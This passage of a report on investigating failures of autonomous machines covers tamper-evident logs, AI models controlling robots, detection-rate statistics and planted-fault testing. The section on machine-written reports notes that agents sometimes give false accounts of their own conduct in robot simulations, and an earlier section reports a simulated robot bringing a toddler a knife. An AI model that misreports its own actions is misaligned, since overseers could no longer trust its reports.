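The exercise had only one team of investigators, so it can't show how much the recorder improved their conclusions. A better test would let one team use only the witnesses, another only the log and a third both, then compare their answers with what the organisers had planned. The team with only the log would be working under the same conditions as people investigating an accident at an empty site.

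### Who keeps the record

In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), Winfield, Winkle and colleagues imagine an elderly woman called Rose, who falls in her kitchen while her care robot fails to raise the alarm. Without a recorder, they write, her family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what went wrong. After real crashes involving automated cars, investigators have needed the manufacturer's help to get data out of its logger.

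In the invented case, the recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the sensors around the flat and had asked aloud for help with it, a request Rose probably didn't understand. The recorder has no entry for the fall. The investigators recommend that the robot alert a maintenance engineer over a separate link, which matters even more in an empty tunnel, where nobody would hear a spoken request.

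Winfield and colleagues would have an independent investigator lead the inquiry, helped by independent experts, a manager from the site and one of the manufacturer's senior engineers. This would use the manufacturer's knowledge without putting it in charge. But independent investigators can't do much if only the company has kept the log. The draft standard gives each record a checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents, which reveals accidental damage. The checksum isn't cryptographic, so someone who altered a record could easily calculate a new one to match.

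The safest solution is to give an outside body a full copy of the log, as New Zealand's fishing boats do with their video. A company that worried about trade secrets, or had only a slow connection, could instead send a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every hour, a short code that no longer matches if anybody changes the file. The outside body couldn't read the log, but it could later check that the company had handed over the original. It would also notice if the fingerprints stopped arriving, and could ask why while the staff still remembered.

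A fingerprint of a machine's log is no use if the machine disappears, because nobody can reconstruct the log from the fingerprint. A vehicle going under an ice shelf would need to send its most important readings while still within range.

### AI models that control robots and watch video

Most of the machines described so far follow maps and fixed rules, but general-purpose AI models have begun to control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reported a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep its notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new scene with different lighting and layout.

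The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the next two in 43 and 41. Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, using an abacus or fitting a part on a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal each time without disturbing a package. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

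Results like these go out of date quickly. Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best system can now complete 43% of the tasks on five benchmarks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier. Results also depend on how the model is connected to the robot. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a ready-made controller. A recorder needs to store the versions of both the model and the controller, because replacing either could change how the robot behaves.

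Good behaviour in a written test may not carry over to a robot. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to describe what they would do. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the failure rates don't show what to expect in ordinary use.

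Models can also review video, which would save people a lot of time, but seeing is still one of their weaker abilities. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

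The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The test consists of questions that at least one model had got wrong, so a model may do better on ordinary footage. Still, a mine that tests its video reviewer once on each type of fault could easily overestimate how reliably it will detect them.

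Dust, fog or a dirty lens often makes pictures from remote sites worse than those in a benchmark. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported in October 2026 on RoboColiseum, a simulated test in which noise or a partly blocked lens lowered the scores of all four general-purpose models. In another part of the test, a model put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its previous actions, but in only two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. A person watching would soon have noticed the repetition, and a simple program could have detected it from the log.

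### Checking a written account against the records

AI models could also write first drafts of incident reports, which would save work for the mine controllers who write up each shift by hand. A model could read a whole night of telemetry and describe every emergency stop in plain language.

Machine-written reports are risky because people may read them instead of the data. A summary has to leave things out, and it can sound complete even when half the sensors were off. If a model learns from old reports in which staff filed driverless truck incidents as "financial", it will probably file new ones the same way. It may also misread a picture and then give a plausible explanation based on the mistake. Agents also sometimes give false accounts of their own conduct, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues found in some of their robot simulations.

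Each statement in a machine-written report should give the time and the record it is based on, so that a person can look it up. This makes errors in the report easy to catch, but not omissions. To find omissions, someone has to select shifts at random, including ones with no reported incidents, and write an account of each from the raw data before seeing the model's version. If the person finds ten events and the model's report includes seven of them, the model's detection rate on that sample is 70%.

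Even a perfect summary can't include what the recorder didn't store. In the 2019 incident in which two stopped trucks drove off as operators were boarding them, the sensors hadn't detected the person about to climb aboard. A model working from the log could have accurately written that the trucks resumed work once the obstruction cleared, without mentioning that person.

### What a clean record can prove

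Suppose a machine has completed n trials and nobody has recorded a failure. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have happened yet. Statisticians usually give an upper limit, which is the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times:

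(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With few trials, the shortcut gives a limit that is a little too high. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts on the toy piano, which gives an exact limit of 26%, not 30%, so its results are compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

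This calculation assumes that somebody records every failure. If only a fraction d of failures gets into the record, the chance of a recorded failure in each trial is p × d, and the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

With d = 0.2, the limit after 3,000 trials rises to 0.5%. At that rate, the machine would have failed about 15 times. About three of those failures would normally be recorded, but there is a 5% chance that none would be.

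| Share of failures recorded (d) | Upper limit after 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 15,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 60,000 |

A company with d = 0.2 could reach a limit of 0.1% by running five times as many trials or by recording every failure. Better recording is often cheaper, and it gives engineers more failures to learn from.

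The trials also have to be independent and similar to future work. If a truck makes 100 trips a day for 30 dry days, it has completed 3,000 trips but has never driven on a wet road. If rain or a badly drawn map would make it slide on nearly every trip on certain days, the sample is closer to 30 days than to 3,000 trips, and the limit is about 10% of days. Older trials count for less after a major software change.

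If the recorder was off during 600 of the 3,000 trials because somebody forgot to switch it on, it's fine to leave those trials out and use n = 2,400. But a failure may have stopped the recorder, for example by cutting the power, in which case the missing trials are the ones most likely to contain failures.

### Planting faults to measure detection

The formula is useful only if somebody can estimate d, and a clean record provides no information about it. One way to estimate it is to plant faults and count how many reach the safety record. Engineers might freeze a camera picture, put a dummy on the road or enter a wrong boundary in a test area. The count should cover the whole process, because a regulator searching the safety record would not find an alarm that a controller saw but filed under "financial".

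If engineers plant 50 faults and ten reach the record, the estimate of d is 20%. With so few faults, the plausible range is about 10% to 34%, so after 3,000 clean trials the upper limit on the failure rate could be from 0.3% to 1%. Even if all 50 had reached the record, the monitoring could still miss up to 6% of such faults, by the 3/n rule.

Equipment that people rarely use is especially worth testing. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former oil industry engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre is evident because the driver notices it, but a flat spare tyre stays hidden until somebody needs it. On a driverless truck, a broken backup camera or emergency brake could stay hidden for months because uneventful trips would not expose it.

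*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's developers wrote 20 requirements, covering matters such as collisions and how hard the gripper may press. They then planted faults, and programs that monitored the arm as it worked detected them.

But planted faults are probably easier to notice than real ones. Engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and they have often designed the monitoring to catch those same faults. A planted fault also tends to begin suddenly on an otherwise working machine, while a real one may develop over weeks or combine with something else. Staff may pay more attention if they suspect a test. These differences make the estimate of d too high and the limit on the failure rate too low. If real faults are only half as likely to be noticed as planted ones, the true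 limit is twice the calculated one.

The test is more realistic if someone other than the designers chooses the faults and introduces some gradually. Replaying data from past failures also helps, especially failures that people noticed only by luck. The drilling rig that passed a line of cones is a good example, because monitoring that only compared its position with the boundary in its software would miss the same mistake again.

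Staff should know that tests happen but not when. A controller might dismiss a real alarm as another test, much as Enbridge's controllers explained away real leak alarms. Controllers should therefore respond to every alarm in the same way, and only somebody outside the control room should be able to call off the response.

### Estimating failures that nobody found

Another method uses real failures. Suppose a site's logs contain 40 failures over some period. People who review the video without seeing the logs find 30, and 20 of these are also in the logs. Together, the logs and the review contain 50 different failures.

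The reviewers found 20 of the 40 failures in the logs, or half. If they were equally good at finding the failures that aren't in the logs, their 30 should be about half of all failures, which makes the total 60:

estimated total = (failures in logs × failures in review) ÷ failures in both = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

| | Found in review | Not found in review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In logs | 20 | 20 | 40 |
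| Not in logs | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

About ten failures would then be missing from both sources. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The method assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a failure in the logs is no more likely than any other to turn up in the review. This is rarely quite true, because a violent collision will appear in both, while a slight drift out of lane may appear in neither. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate is too low. In an extreme case, if another 40 failures left no trace in either source, the calculation would still give 60, although the true total was 100.

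People can also accidentally make their sources depend on each other. If reviewers watch the video only when the log shows an alarm, they will rarely find failures that the log missed. A summary that an AI model writes from the logs isn't a second source. Using two AI models to process the same video is a bit better, but both may miss the same blurred truck.

The estimate can also be too high if the camera's clock and the truck's clock disagree, because an analyst may then fail to match records of the same event. With 15 matches instead of 20, the estimate rises from 60 to 80, so the two clocks in Winfield's draft standard are worth having. The estimate is also too high if reviewers concentrate on periods when the logs were blank, or if one source contains many false alarms. But conspicuous failures tend to appear in both sources, which lowers the estimate, so it is usually safest to treat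 the result as a minimum.

### Withdrawing observers in stages

Before sending a dangerous machine to an empty site, a company can run it where observers can watch safely, such as a fenced test road with a viewing platform. The observers write down every failure they see without looking at the machine's log, and somebody later compares their list with the log.

Suppose the observers note 60 failures and the log contains 54 of them. The estimated detection probability is 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 80% to 96%. The company should decide in advance on the lowest acceptable value for the bottom of that range. If it chose 75%, it can begin to withdraw the observers, but if it chose 90%, it needs more trials or better instruments, even though the estimate is 90%.

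In the next stage, observers might attend a tenth of the shifts, chosen at random, and watch from a safe place. If the machine's staff report twice as many incidents on those shifts as on the others, they are probably leaving some out when nobody is watching, as many fishing crews did. Later, the company could replace most visits with planted faults and occasional inspections of the ground and the machine for unexplained damage. After a major change to the software, the cameras or the control room's staffing, it should bring the observers back temporarily.

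This costs money and delays some of the safety benefit, because people may have to keep doing the dangerous job in the meantime. Where that job is killing people, a company could reasonably send in the machine at once and measure detection on a second machine elsewhere. Observers must stay at a safe distance. If they can't see well from there, a few extra cameras on poles are better than a person at the roadside, although the cameras will miss things that a person would hear or smell.

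### From the trial site to the real one

A detection rate measured on a well-kept test road will usually overstate how many failures would be detected at a mine in the rainy season. Suppose monitoring detects 95% of failures in good conditions but only 40% when dust covers the cameras or the network drops out. If a tenth of the failures at the trial site happen in bad conditions, overall detection is about 90%. If half of the failures at the real site happen in bad conditions, the same equipment detects only about 68%.

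The company can allow for this by measuring detection separately in good and bad conditions, then adjusting for how often failures happen in each at the real site. It has to create bad conditions during the trial, for example by dirtying the lenses or switching off the network. It also has to know the conditions at the real site, so it may need to send instruments there before the machine.

Simulation allows far more trials than a test road, but it is less like the real site. When the developers of the space debris arm moved from simulation to hardware, they found problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory. Farrell and colleagues also describe a mine-inspection drone that is supposed to retrace its path and land safely if it loses its signal. Its developers tested it in a laboratory and in simulated mines, but they still need stronger evidence of how it performs in harsh conditions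 underground.

They could get some of that evidence by cutting the signal in a well-lit tunnel that people can enter, and then in longer and dustier ones. Teams that send vehicles under ice shelves can safely introduce faults only in open water, so they can't measure how well a vehicle would detect a fault that only ice causes.
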